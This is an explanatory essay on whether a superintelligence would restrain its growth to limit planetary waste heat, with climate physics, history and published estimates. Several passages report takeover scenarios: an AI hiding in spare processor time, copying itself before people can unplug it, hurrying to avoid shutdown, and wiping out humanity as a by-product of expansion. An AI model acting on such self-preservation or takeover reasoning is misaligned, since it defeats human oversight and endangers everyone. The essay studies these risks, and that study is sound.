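# Would a superintelligence slow its own growth to limit the heat it produces?

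## What the question asks and where it came from

The energy a machine uses ends up as waste heat. A planet can lose this heat only by radiating it to space, and it radiates more only by getting hotter. A machine that kept adding computers and power plants would therefore warm its planet, eventually enough to damage itself. People who write about the far future of computing have discussed this problem since the late 1990s, and some infer that a sufficiently intelligent machine would foresee it and slow its own growth.

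Suppose a system draws one gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and its power use doubles every year. In year fifteen it uses more power than all of humanity does now. In year twenty-seven, if it runs on fusion or some other fuel, it gives off more heat than the whole Earth absorbs from the Sun. These dates follow from the figures for world energy use and sunlight in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Robert Nachtrieb and Steven Smith, 2026). The system could easily work this out in year one. Would it keep doubling?

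Doublings of power use are a handy measure of how far off a heat limit is, since the count stays the same whether a doubling takes one year or thirty.

### The terms

A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every intellectual task. The usual reason for expecting one to improve quickly goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than the cleverest people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, and that machine could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

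The term now covers any feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems, so that capability rises faster and faster. Good's argument is about design, and better designs might run on the same hardware. Heat matters only to the extent that the loop also needs more computers and power.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. A machine whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to make paperclips would both achieve more with more computers, and both would fail if they were destroyed. Under this thesis, a superintelligence would have reason to grow in order to gain resources, but also reason to take some care not to overheat its own processors, since it needs them to survive.

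A singleton is a single agent, or a group acting as one, that faces no serious rival. Because it isn't racing anyone, it may be able to accept a delay that a system with competitors could not.

### Why energy use ends as heat

Nearly all the energy a machine uses becomes heat, usually within moments. Current warms a chip as it meets resistance. The fan that cools the chip moves air, and friction turns that motion into heat too. Light from the status lights warms the walls it hits. A little energy is stored for a while, such as the chemical energy a smelter adds to refined metal, and some light and radio waves go straight out to space.

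Erasing information in a computer also produces a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. For each bit erased, it equals *k*T ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Working logic gates typically give off about 100,000 times that much, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (William Zhu and Lei Zhu, 2026). Chips could therefore become much more efficient, but every joule they use would still end as heat. If a superintelligence used the energy saved to run more chips, its total heat output would not fall.

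A data center sheds heat by passing it to air or water, which carries it somewhere else. The Earth as a whole sits in a vacuum, so in practice it can lose heat only by radiating infrared. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. To radiate twice as much, a planet must become about 19 percent hotter in kelvins, which for the Earth means tens of degrees.

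### Three claims that people run together

The question is about self-restraint, meaning a system's choice to grow more slowly than it could. Heat could also limit a superintelligence without any such choice, for example if it grew until its chips failed. Yeast in a vat stops growing in the same way, when the alcohol it produces poisons it. Evidence that growth must stop somewhere therefore doesn't show whether a superintelligence would restrain itself.

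The disputed claim is that the system would choose to slow down to protect itself, which physics alone cannot establish. The system must foresee the heat damage, the damage must affect something it needs, and slowing down must be better than its other options, which include moving the hot machinery elsewhere or tolerating the damage. Most of the difficulty lies in comparing those options.

Whether the system would slow down to protect others is another separate question. People and crops die at temperatures that well-built machinery can withstand. A system that protected only its processors might keep growing until the heat had killed everyone, while one that cared about people would stop much earlier, long before its own hardware was at risk. So even a good argument that a superintelligence would protect itself from heat doesn't show that anyone else would survive.

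Readers who mix up these claims can easily take unwarranted comfort from them. A solid calculation shows that the Earth can shed only so much heat, but concluding that a clever machine would therefore behave moderately also requires premises about what the machine wants and what else it could do.

### From the mailing lists to the physics papers

The discussion began among the extropians, a loose movement of technological optimists whose mailing lists were a main place for speculating about machine intelligence and nanotechnology. In August 1999 they were debating how much power people could use once they had molecular machines. Robert Bradbury, a regular on the lists, had asked the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who called the planet's tolerance for heat the "hypsithermal limit". A reply in the thread *Understanding nanotech* (1999) quotes Bradbury as saying that Freitas's answer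 was 100 to 1,000 kilowatts per person, compared with an average of about 2.5 today. Bradbury added that anyone who wanted more would have to borrow or buy it from someone else, at least if they meant to be ethical.

Several of the later arguments already appeared in the replies to that thread. Billy Brown (1999) pointed out that sunlight turns to heat on the Earth anyway, so a factory that intercepts some of it first adds nothing to the total. He also expected anyone with really big projects to leave for the wider solar system. Another member proposed beaming the heat away with lasers. Bradbury (1999) doubted this would work, since the best lasers he knew of turned only about 60 percent of their electricity into light, and turning waste heat into light would be harder still. The participants were discussing people and their technology. They treated the heat limit as a fact of physics and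 a budget to share fairly, and none of them discussed a machine making decisions.

AI entered the discussion in May 2002, in a thread titled *Post Singularity Earth*. ("Singularity" was the lists' word for the point at which machines outstrip human intelligence and change becomes too fast to follow.) The members were discussing whether AIs would take the planet apart for "computronium", matter rearranged to compute. Bradbury (2002) replied that a planet made of computronium would have "a *very* big heat dissipation problem", with cooling towers reaching up 100 kilometers. He thought humanity would get at least a thousand years to adapt, mainly because of the time and energy it takes to haul matter out of gravity wells, and mentioned heat only as a side remark. Lee Corbin replied that in some likely scenarios people wouldn't have a thousand minutes, and asked why an AI could not transform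 the Earth's surface within days or weeks. Eugen Leitl (2002) granted that growth has kinetic limits but noted that exponential processes ramp up quickly. Starting from small, easily reached bodies, he wrote, it would not take many years to dim the Sun.

Over the next few days, the discussion turned to whether people would notice the heat. Bradbury (2002) argued that an AI that improved very suddenly would have to be in one place, because signals cannot travel faster than light. Such a concentrated machine would draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so people would notice it and shut it down. Corbin (2002) replied that an ordinary office building already holds a great deal of computing power, and that a system inside one might have spread copies of itself elsewhere before anyone could act.

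Two days earlier, Bradbury (2002) had himself argued for speed, writing that an AI fighting people who are unplugging their computers has to add capacity faster than they remove it. He also held in the same thread that leaving early for space made much more sense than converting the Earth. In these exchanges, heat is an obstacle or something that could give the AI away. The closest thing to restraint is Bradbury's suggestion that an AI could survive by taking just 1 percent of the processor time of all the world's computers, but the motive there is to hide, not to limit heat.

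The thread closest to this question, *Singularity heat waste*, dates from July 2006. In it, Bradbury (2006) described growth as a series of plateaus. The first comes when easily available energy runs out. The second is the heat capacity of the Earth, which he put at about 10 kilograms of working nanotechnology for each of 10 billion people. A civilization could pass this plateau only by re-engineering the planet. The later plateaus are the inner solar system, the whole solar system, and finally the heat capacity of a "Matrioshka brain", a computer built around a star and, in his largest version, several light years across.

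In the message, Bradbury treats the speed of development as a choice. Development could start at the asteroid belt and work outward, which would barely affect the Earth, or it could follow what he called a "burn the bridges behind us" strategy and use up the inner solar system first. The outward route would take decades to centuries longer, which he thought might be entirely acceptable, on the condition that AI-based entities do not overthrow the biological ones. The benefit he had in mind was to the biosphere, so this is an early case for slowing down to protect others. It leaves open whether a machine that had only itself to consider would take the slower route.

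Other messages in the thread dealt with whether the heat was avoidable. Martin Striz suggested that heat might be a problem only for semiconductors. Bradbury replied that the material doesn't matter, because erasing information produces heat in any computer, and that a computer can avoid most of this heat, though it runs more slowly, by running its calculation forward, saving the result and then running the calculation backward. Another member, BillK (2006), compared giant computers to living cells, whose volume grows faster than their surface until the surface can no longer serve the inside. Anders Sandberg described the same trade-off in engineering terms in a paper on planet-sized computers. Spreading a machine out makes it easier to cool, but also makes it harder to supply with energy and increases the time signals take to cross it.

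The subject came up again in the 2020s on forums about AI risk, under the phrase "boiling the oceans". Someone asked what model the phrase was based on, and the answers ranged from quick temperature estimates to the argument that heating the Earth would save an AI very little time. In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* brought the image to a wider public. According to a review on the blog I'd Rather Be Writing, fusion plants multiply in the book's scenario until the Earth is too hot for humans, with the heat limited only by what factories can withstand, and the oceans boil off as coolant.

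The physics papers of 2026 start from the electricity demand of actual data centers. In March, Zhu and Zhu argued in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity for heat will constrain AI more than data or money in the coming decades. On one of the four paths they sketched, the "accelerationist" curve, civilization treats any unused room for heat as wasted computing capacity and grows up to the limit. In an April sequel, they proposed adding AI's heat as a tenth "planetary boundary" to the nine environmental limits that earth scientists already use. They also announced a 6.5-year countdown, which deserves some suspicion because the figure comes from the Earth's entire energy imbalance, caused mostly by greenhouse gases, and Zhu and Zhu themselves call AI's direct heat a minor factor at present.

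The same month, Nachtrieb and Smith, of MIT's business school and the rocket company Blue Origin, coined the term "Kelvin Limit" for the power use at which waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C. In July, *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) listed a "thermal barrier" among the things that could slow AI's production of knowledge, and concluded that getting past it would mean moving the energy-intensive work off the planet.

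These papers make a much stronger case for the heat limit than the mailing lists did, but they contain little about whether a machine would choose to limit its own growth. Nachtrieb and Smith treat the growth rate of AI's power demand as an input to their model. They list forces that might slow that growth, including higher electricity prices and a shortage of training data, but not a decision by the AI. In Zhu and Zhu's account, society chooses the path, and when they imagine an AI infrastructure free of human bottlenecks, they expect it to expand until it overheats the planet.

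Writers who consider what a superintelligence would itself choose fall into three groups. Some think it would foresee the damage from its waste heat and slow its growth to avoid it. Others think its goals, enemies or rivals would push it to grow fast anyway. The third group thinks it would find ways to grow without heating the Earth, for instance by building a Dyson swarm, a very large set of solar collectors orbiting the Sun.

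## How much heat growth would produce, and how soon it would matter

The heat from all the energy people use today warms the Earth by about a hundredth of a degree. Ten doublings would multiply that energy use by about a thousand, and in some climate models this much heat would start a warming that ends only after the oceans evaporate. Energy use could reach that level in centuries or in decades, depending on how fast it grows.

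### The Earth's heat balance

Sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square meter directly facing the Sun. The Earth intercepts this light over a disc, but its surface has four times the area of that disc, so the average is about 340 W/m². Clouds, ice and land reflect about 30 percent. The planet absorbs the rest, about 239 W/m², and must radiate the same amount back to space to keep a steady temperature.

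The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the temperature at which it does so. A perfect radiator gives off

F = σT⁴

watts per square meter, where T is its temperature in kelvins and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting F to 239 gives 255 K, or −18 °C. The actual surface averages 288 K (15 °C), because greenhouse gases absorb much of the infrared coming up from the ground and send part of it back down. The surface gives off about 390 W/m², but only 239 W/m² leaves the planet.

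Machines add to the heat that Earth has to shed. Nachtrieb and Smith put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, an average of 20 terawatts (TW). Spread over the whole Earth, that is 0.04 W/m². Balbi and Lingam (2025) get the same figure in *Waste Heat and Habitability*. They compare it with the 2.7 W/m² of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added, which is nearly seventy times as much.

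Balbi and Lingam write the balance with machines included as

S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

Here S is the incoming sunlight, A the fraction reflected, Q the machines' heat per square meter, and τ a number below 1 that stands for the greenhouse effect. Solving for the warming gives

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/239)^¼ − 1]

For a thousandfold rise in energy use, Q is 39 W/m². The bracket then comes to 0.039, and the warming to 11 K.

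This formula holds the greenhouse effect and the reflectivity fixed, but warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. Balbi and Lingam checked the formula against an earlier climate simulation of heavily industrialized regions, which assumed that machines added 1.2 W/m². The formula gave 0.36 °C of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The formula probably underestimates warming by more over the whole globe and the long run. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds nearly 4 W/m², about the same as a hundredfold rise in energy use. For that doubling, the formula gives 1.2 °C, while climate scientists' usual central estimate is 3 °C once the oceans have finished warming.

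The table counts only direct heat and assumes that the energy comes from fusion, fission or fossil fuels, not sunlight. The last two columns count from today and assume that all of the world's energy use grows at the stated rate.

| Power use | Added heat (W/m²) | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks | Doublings from today | Years at 2% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
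| Today (20 TW) | 0.04 | 0.01 K | about 0.03 K | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times (2,000 TW) | 4 | 1.2 K | about 3 K | 6.6 | 230 | 31 |
| 600 times (12,000 TW) | 24 | 7 K | runaway may begin | 9.2 | 320 | 43 |
| 1,000 times (20,000 TW) | 39 | 11 K | possibly no stable temperature | 10 | 345 | 46 |
| 11,000 times (220,000 TW) | 430 | 85 K, from 15 °C to 100 °C | far past the runaway | 13.4 | 465 | 62 |
| 22,000 times (440,000 TW), the Kelvin Limit as published | 860 | 118 K, from −18 °C to 100 °C | far past the runaway | 14.4 | 500 | 67 |

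The last two rows differ because Nachtrieb and Smith start from 255 K, the temperature at which the Earth radiates to space. Their limit is a surface temperature, and the surface is already at 288 K. Starting from 288 K halves the heat needed to reach 100 °C, so at 15 percent annual growth the limit would arrive about five years sooner, and the error hardly changes their conclusion.

### Why the climate could run away first

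The formula also assumes that a hotter surface always sends more heat to space. On a planet with oceans, this eventually stops being true, as *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains in detail. As the surface warms, water evaporates until the lower atmosphere holds so much vapor that almost no infrared from the ground gets through. The heat that reaches space then comes from a higher layer, where the vapor is thinner. The temperature of that layer depends on the properties of water vapor and hardly at all on the ground beneath. Further heating adds more vapor at the bottom, but the upper layer radiates about the same amount of heat as before.

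Goldblatt and Watson cite calculations that put this ceiling at 290 and 310 W/m². If the planet takes in more than that, the surface keeps warming until it reaches about 1,400 K, by which time the oceans have evaporated. At that temperature, the surface glows at shorter wavelengths that water vapor lets through, and the planet again loses heat as fast as it gains it. Since the Earth already absorbs 239 W/m², machines could add only 51 to 71 W/m² before reaching the ceiling. That is 1,300 to 1,800 times today's energy use, or 10 to 11 doublings, which is three or four doublings short of the Kelvin Limit.

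A three-dimensional climate model produces a similar but somewhat lower limit. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) raised the average sunlight step by step from today's 341 W/m². Above about 350 W/m², permanent polar ice disappeared. At 375 W/m², some land was near 100 °C, though the sea surface stayed moderate, and beyond that point the model reached no stable temperature. At today's reflectivity, the Earth would absorb about 24 W/m² of the extra 34 W/m². Machines would add as much heat at roughly 600 times present energy use, just over nine doublings from now.

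That paper's title includes the word *increased* because simpler models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of moist air, had predicted a runaway at even lower levels of sunlight. In the three-dimensional model, dry air sinking over the subtropics lets extra heat escape. As the planet warmed, clouds formed higher up, where they trapped more heat than they reflected, which was the opposite of the effect earlier researchers expected.

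Leconte and colleagues modeled a brighter Sun, but nobody seems to have run a similar model for a planet covered in machines. The nearest published case is *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (Kane and Miles, 2026), which studies rocky planets heated from within as their stars' gravity flexes them. It adds this internal heat to the absorbed starlight, compares the total with a runaway threshold of 295 W/m², and identifies two planets whose internal heat alone may exceed the threshold. Machines that burn fuel would add heat to the Earth's balance in the same way. Carbon dioxide instead makes it harder for heat to leave, and Goldblatt and Watson think it could probably not cause a full runaway even in principle.

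The estimates above are quite uncertain. They range from 600 to 1,800 times present energy use, and Goldblatt and Watson say that hot, steamy atmospheres are poorly understood. But energy use would grow from the lowest estimate to the highest in fewer than two doublings.

The oceans would not boil away at 100 °C, because water vapor already in the air would have raised the pressure and therefore the boiling point. Goldblatt and Watson note that some liquid ocean remains up to 647 K (374 °C). Vaporizing all of it would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules. Machines running at the published Kelvin Limit would need around 250 years to supply that much energy, even if none of the heat escaped.

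### Centuries at past growth rates

People have been forecasting trouble from direct heat for more than fifty years. Balbi and Lingam quote the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that the heat people produce would rival the heat from the Sun within two hundred years if energy use kept growing at the same rate. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner set the acceptable limit at 1 K of warming, which he expected when energy use reached 2,100 TW, about a hundred times today's level. At the 7 percent annual growth then typical of Western economies, he expected the world to reach that limit around 2050.

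Growth slowed, so the forecast will be off by centuries. In *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018) redid the calculation with worldwide data, which gave growth of 2 percent a year for recent decades and 2.6 percent a year since 1850. If those trends continue, direct heat will contribute substantially to climate change by about 2260 and add about 12 K by around 2400. Other estimates agree on the order of magnitude. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) gives about 3 °C from waste heat within a few hundred years. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) includes both greenhouse warming and waste heat, and allows 7 °C in total. Under those assumptions, an economy growing at 2 percent a year reaches the limit within a few centuries at best.

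Balbi and Lingam asked how long any civilization on an Earth-like planet could keep growing. They chose two danger points, warming of 6 K and of 42 K. Some ecological models suggest that a 6 K rise could collapse the world's biodiversity. In many models, the upper air becomes moist enough near 42 K of warming for the planet to lose its water to space, though Leconte and colleagues found that the upper air stayed too cold and dry for this. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, 6 K of warming takes about 520 times today's energy use, and 42 K about 4,400 times. If energy use had grown by 1 percent a year from its 1800 level, warming would reach 6 K after about 970 years and 42 K after nearly 1,200. Balbi and Lingam say their formula probably underestimates the warming because it leaves out feedbacks, so the real times would be shorter.

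A second result in Balbi and Lingam's paper looks wrong. They conclude that heat would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable before its civilization passed 0.85 to 0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by power use. Humanity scores about 0.73 today, and each further 0.1 means ten times the power, so a score of 0.9 is only fifty times today's use. By their own formula, that would warm the Earth by 0.6 K. They seem to have left one quantity in multiples of the Earth's sunlight instead of converting it to watts. Converting it raises the ceiling to about 1.2, and raises the corresponding limit on a civilization's lifetime at 1 percent growth from under 1,000 years to about 1,350. The 6 K and 42 K estimates do not depend on this step.

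They see three possible futures for a growing civilization. It can keep growing until it dies out, level off, or move its heat off the planet.

### Decades, if everything grew like data centers

Nachtrieb and Smith get a much earlier date because they use a much higher growth rate. The time to reach a limit is the natural logarithm of the required increase divided by the growth rate. Reaching the Kelvin Limit requires a 22,000-fold increase. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, and dividing that by a growth rate of 0.15 per year gives 67 years.

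The 15 percent growth rate comes from data centers, whose power demand grew by 12.7 percent a year after 2015 and by 15 percent a year over the latest five years. But the calculation applies that rate to the world's whole energy supply, including the oil burned in cars and the coal burned in steel mills. The 67-year estimate would be right only if that whole supply started growing at 15 percent a year now.

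Data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. Nachtrieb and Smith call this AI's share, but the data they plot are for data centers in general. World electricity use averages a little over 3 terawatts, so data centers use roughly 50 gigawatts, or one four-hundredth of all human energy use. At 15 percent annual growth, starting from 50 gigawatts instead of all human energy use adds about 40 years to the time needed to reach each limit. Growth would then reach the Kelvin Limit in about 107 years and the start of the runaway in Leconte and colleagues' model in about 83 years. Nachtrieb and Smith also project that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, which is possible only if other electricity use hardly grows.

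A blog post on the paper *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) correctly points out that 67 years is an upper bound on how long people would have, since the Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100 °C. The runaway strengthens this point. But the post mistakes the paper's starting figure for the demand of data centers alone.

The larger doubt is whether the growth would last. Von Hoerner's 7 percent was also a measured rate, and it did not hold for even one more generation. A superintelligence that could build its own power plants and factories might sustain a high rate for longer than people have, or grow even faster. Growing from today's data centers to the start of the runaway requires about 18 doublings, which would take 18 years at one doubling a year, or a year and a half at one a month. The physics in these papers does not show which rate is realistic.

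### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu's countdown to 1.5 °C of warming above preindustrial temperatures is 6.5 years, far shorter than any of these times. They allow the Earth a further 0.3 °C of warming and multiply this by the heat needed to warm the climate system by one degree, 4.76 × 10²³ joules, to get 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They then divide by the heat the Earth is now accumulating, 2.19 × 10²² joules a year.

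The arithmetic is correct, but the 2.19 × 10²² joules is the Earth's whole energy imbalance for a year. The Earth absorbs 1.36 W/m² more sunlight than it emits as infrared, mostly because of greenhouse gases. The same method gives much longer times if it counts only the direct heat from machines. All human energy use releases 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules a year, about 3 percent of the imbalance, and at today's rate would take about 220 years to use up the allowance. Data centers alone would take about 90,000 years.

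Zhu and Zhu also describe an accelerated path on which heat from computing cuts the countdown to four or five years. That would require computers to give off, on average and starting immediately, ten to twenty times as much heat as all human energy use does now. The countdown is a rough estimate of how soon greenhouse warming will pass 1.5 °C, and it is of very little use for predicting when a growing AI's own heat would become a problem for the AI.

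### When power grows faster than the Earth can warm

The table gives the temperatures at which the Earth would eventually settle. Reaching them would take time, mostly because the oceans absorb so much heat. At a thousand times today's energy use, machines would release 6.3 × 10²³ joules a year. Given Zhu and Zhu's figure for the climate's heat capacity, that would warm the surface by about 1.3 K in the first year, toward a final rise of 11 K or much more.

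If power doubled every year, the machines would have released only enough heat to warm the surface by about 40 °C when they reached the published Kelvin Limit. If power doubled every month, the surface would have warmed by only 3 or 4 °C at that point. These numbers are rough, and land would warm faster than sea. Still, a fast-growing system that relied on the Earth's temperature to decide when to stop would build far too much before it stopped. It would have to predict the danger, which is not hard.

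### Freitas's replicators

Robert Freitas wrote the most detailed study of very fast growth, which concerns self-replicating machines. The extropians were discussing his "hypsithermal limit" in 1999. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) puts that limit at about 1,000 TW for all the machinery on Earth, fifty times today's energy use, and mentions speculation by climatologists that about 2,000 TW might melt the polar ice caps. In Leconte and colleagues' model, the permanent ice disappears at an added heat equivalent to some 3,000 TW, fairly close to the climatologists' guess.

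A year later, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) applied the same reasoning to a disaster in which microscopic robots eat living things and turn them into more robots. If each robot could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing else limited them, they could convert all life on Earth in about two hours. But building a kilogram of robots would release around 100 megajoules of heat. The last doubling, which would convert the remaining half of all living matter, would release so much heat at once that it could burn or boil the material the robots were feeding on.

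Freitas therefore chose a maximum temperature and divided the heat released in the last doubling by the rate at which the Earth could radiate extra heat at that temperature. This gives the shortest time the last doubling can take without making the planet any hotter. The whole process takes about 20 months if the robots keep the warming to about 4 °C, or about three weeks if they let the planet reach the boiling point of water. Once the robots reach their heat limit, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, because the population doubles while the heat it may give off stays the same. In one of his examples, the last 17 doublings take seven months instead of half an hour.

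Freitas found these results reassuring because the heat from fast-growing robots would make them detectable, while robots that stayed cool would grow slowly enough to leave people many months to find them. He noted that growing slowly to limit heat is also the best strategy for robots trying to hide.

Other nanotechnology enthusiasts soon found weaknesses. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, calculated that the heat output that warms the planet by 4 °C is only six or seven doublings below the output that brings it to 100 °C. At 100 seconds per doubling, that leaves about ten minutes to respond once the first warming is detected. Finney assumed that temperature follows heat output instantly, but even at the final output, warming the air alone to 100 °C would take about two weeks. Plants covered in robots would cook much sooner, however, because the still air around them carries heat away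 slowly. The objection therefore holds for the living things that matter most, though not for the planet's average temperature.

McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected that heat need not slow the robots. They could break down living matter with mild, water-based chemistry at first, then switch to methods that tolerate higher temperatures as their surroundings warmed, though McCluskey expected this to change Freitas's numbers only a little. They could also move heat from areas where they were still feeding to areas they had already stripped, but he did not try to quantify this effect.

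His third suggestion, that robots do not have to digest everything they destroy, weakens the estimate most. They could turn a tenth of the living matter into more robots, cut up the rest and store it for later. Destruction would then spread about ten times faster for the same amount of heat, and McCluskey saw no reason to think this was the worst strategy available. He argued that if heat does limit such machines, the limit should be based on the least energy needed to kill living things, which may be far less than the energy needed to rebuild them as robots.

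## The case that it would slow down

Freitas's robots stay cool only if someone programs a maximum temperature into them. A superintelligence would have to choose its own limit. People who expect it to do so usually give their reason in a sentence or two, roughly that nothing so clever would cook itself. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Enough heat would damage the machine's hardware.
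2. The machine could predict the damage early enough to avoid it.
3. Its goals require it to keep working for a long time.
4. Growing more slowly would cost it less than the damage would.

If all four claims are true, a machine that pursues its goals competently will slow down before it harms itself. The claims about damage and prediction are mostly about engineering, and they hold up well. The argument is weaker where it depends on the machine's goals and how long it would have to wait.

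### Heat would damage the hardware

Manufacturers typically rate today's processors for temperatures up to about 100 °C. A chip also has to be hotter than its surroundings to lose heat to them. Suppose a chip runs at 90 °C and its cooling water comes in at 20 °C. If the water warmed to 60 °C, the temperature difference would shrink from 70 degrees to 30, and the same equipment would carry away less than half as much heat. The machine could refrigerate the water, but that would use power and add still more heat outside.

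A commenter in a 2023 forum discussion about whether an AI would use up all the matter within its reach argued that waste heat becomes lethal to the AI as well as to living things long before industry has turned more than a tiny fraction of a planet's surface into energy. Calculation supports this. By *E* = *mc*², turning 40 million tonnes of matter into energy, the mass of a cube of water about 340 meters on a side, would release enough energy to vaporize the oceans.

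The same commenter thought ordinary environmental regulation could stop the buildout even if the AI did not hold back, unless the builders also controlled serious military power. Hardware on that scale would take time to build and would cause smaller problems along the way.

Tougher hardware would let a superintelligence tolerate more heat, perhaps much more, but some limit would remain. NASA engineers have already run simple silicon carbide circuits, intended for use on Venus, at about 500 °C. But the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, called the Landauer limit, rises in proportion to absolute temperature and is about 2.6 times as high at 500 °C as at room temperature. In a runaway greenhouse, the surface would also keep warming past 500 °C and settle only at about 1,100 °C.

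### It would see the damage coming

The basic calculation takes a few lines and is already published. The details are less certain, but a cautious machine could use the lowest estimate of where runaway warming would begin. If the highest estimate turned out to be right, the machine would have given up 1.6 doublings of power use on Earth, a small loss compared with the planet's whole industrial base.

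Knowing about a danger doesn't always lead to action, so an intelligent system wouldn't necessarily be prudent. Scientists have given governments good forecasts of greenhouse warming for decades, and emissions have kept rising. But much of that failure happens because the people who burn the fuel are mostly not the people who suffer the damage. A singleton would get all the benefit of its growth and bear all the harm to its own hardware. Several competing systems would be much closer to the human position.

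### It would need to last

Instrumental convergence suggests that a superintelligence would try to keep itself running, since a machine that has stopped working can't do much for its goals. There are exceptions, such as a machine whose only goal is to win a war within a week, which has little reason to care whether the planet is still cool in ten years. But most goals that would lead a system to multiply its power use a thousandfold are more open-ended. A system trying to produce as many theorems or paperclips as possible, for example, will want to go on producing them.

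Self-preservation gives a superintelligence a stronger reason to limit its heat before it spreads beyond Earth than afterwards. While all of its industry is on Earth, overheating the planet threatens everything it has. But a program can outlive any particular computer, so a superintelligence with copies of itself on the Moon could survive the loss of every processor on Earth, provided it had enough working industry somewhere. Once it has factories elsewhere that can build more factories, Earth is only one of its assets, and it might decide to sacrifice the planet.

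### Waiting would cost little

The best-known short argument that a superintelligence would leave the oceans alone comes from the forum discussion of "boiling the oceans". The commenter conceded that boiling them would make sense for a technologically mature civilization that wanted to increase its energy and computing power as fast as possible. But the commenter estimated that this would bring progress forward by several years at most, and possibly by only days or hours, depending on how quickly the civilization could build up industry in space. The commenter's median guess was several days, though a few months seemed plausible.

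The commenter gave three reasons for expecting the oceans to survive. First, growing fast enough to boil them would save so little time that it would matter only to a system that is in a conflict, or to one that is both impatient and very ambitious about resources. Second, people would care somewhat about keeping their oceans, and their preferences would probably have some influence even after an AI takeover. Third, by the time anyone could boil the oceans, better methods of negotiating and making binding commitments would probably have brought peace.

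None of these reasons is that the heat would hurt the machine. The comment mostly supports the premise that a superintelligence would lose little by waiting. But the system would not really be waiting, because it would keep growing in space and would restrain itself only on Earth, until it had moved its industry off the planet.

Ryan Greenblatt develops the same argument in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, which is about how many people would die if AIs seized power. He estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He also estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs would eventually control. Preserving the Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people alive in shelters, but he thinks it would probably still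 take less than a billionth.

Greenblatt's estimates suggest that an AI would give up little by holding back to spare people, but he doesn't think self-interest would lead it to do so. If AIs had no motive to keep people alive, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth, and he lists boiling the oceans among the ways it might happen. He evidently doesn't expect an AI's concern for its own hardware to stop it in time to save people.

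He also names conditions under which the AIs would not delay even if they would lose very little by it. They might be in an industrial race that they couldn't coordinate to end. They might neglect a very small priority, as people and organizations constantly do. Or they might be impatient, which in his example means that a month's delay would lose them much more than one part in a million of what they value.

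An agent that values next year's results just 0.0012 percent less than this year's loses a millionth of their value by waiting a month. At 5 percent a year, a rate economists would find unremarkable in a person, it loses 0.4 percent. That loss could easily outweigh a faint concern for people, but not a 1 percent chance of losing everything, so the same agent would still wait a month to remove that much danger to itself.

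In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) gave the general reason why a patient agent should put safety ahead of speed. He was writing about the happy lives that people could live in space in the future. Every year of delay loses a year's worth of those lives. That is an enormous number on plausible assumptions, but a tiny share of the total.

Suppose the future could last a billion years and be about equally good throughout. A delay of 10 million years would then lose a hundredth of its value, and raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point would gain at least as much. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce the risk of extinction or permanent failure by one percentage point.

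The same calculation applies to heat. Suppose a machine could save a year by overheating the Earth, at a one-in-a-million risk of crippling itself before it had spread to space. The year is worth a billionth of its future, but the expected loss from the risk is a millionth, which is a thousand times as much. The machine should therefore wait, even if it thinks the danger is very remote.

This is probably the strongest argument for restraint, but it has two weaknesses. Bostrom was advising utilitarians, who count a happy life as equally good whenever someone lives it, and a machine may have been built to care much more about the near future. The same arithmetic would also justify hurrying if hurrying were safer. A one-in-a-million chance that people would shut the machine down while it waited would be an equally strong reason to hurry.

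Jessica Taylor gives another reason for caution in *On Eating the Sun*, an essay predicting that machines will take the Sun apart within 10,000 years and use at least half of its mass-energy for computers and supporting equipment. She contrasts agents that compete for resources, which would be under pressure to build machines quickly, with a "coordinated regime", which acts as a singleton even if it has many members. A coordinated regime would also want technology soon, other things being equal, but it would plan for the long term. She suggests it might be "somewhat 'environmentalist'" about decisions that are hard to reverse, such as using up a lot of energy.

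She still expects the coordinated regime to consume the Sun, because it could later convert its machines into other machines. That reasoning works less well for the Earth's oceans. If a hot, moist atmosphere lost its hydrogen to space, the machine could not easily get the water back. A machine unsure what it would later need might therefore keep the oceans, though no one knows how much they would be worth to it as coolant or raw material.

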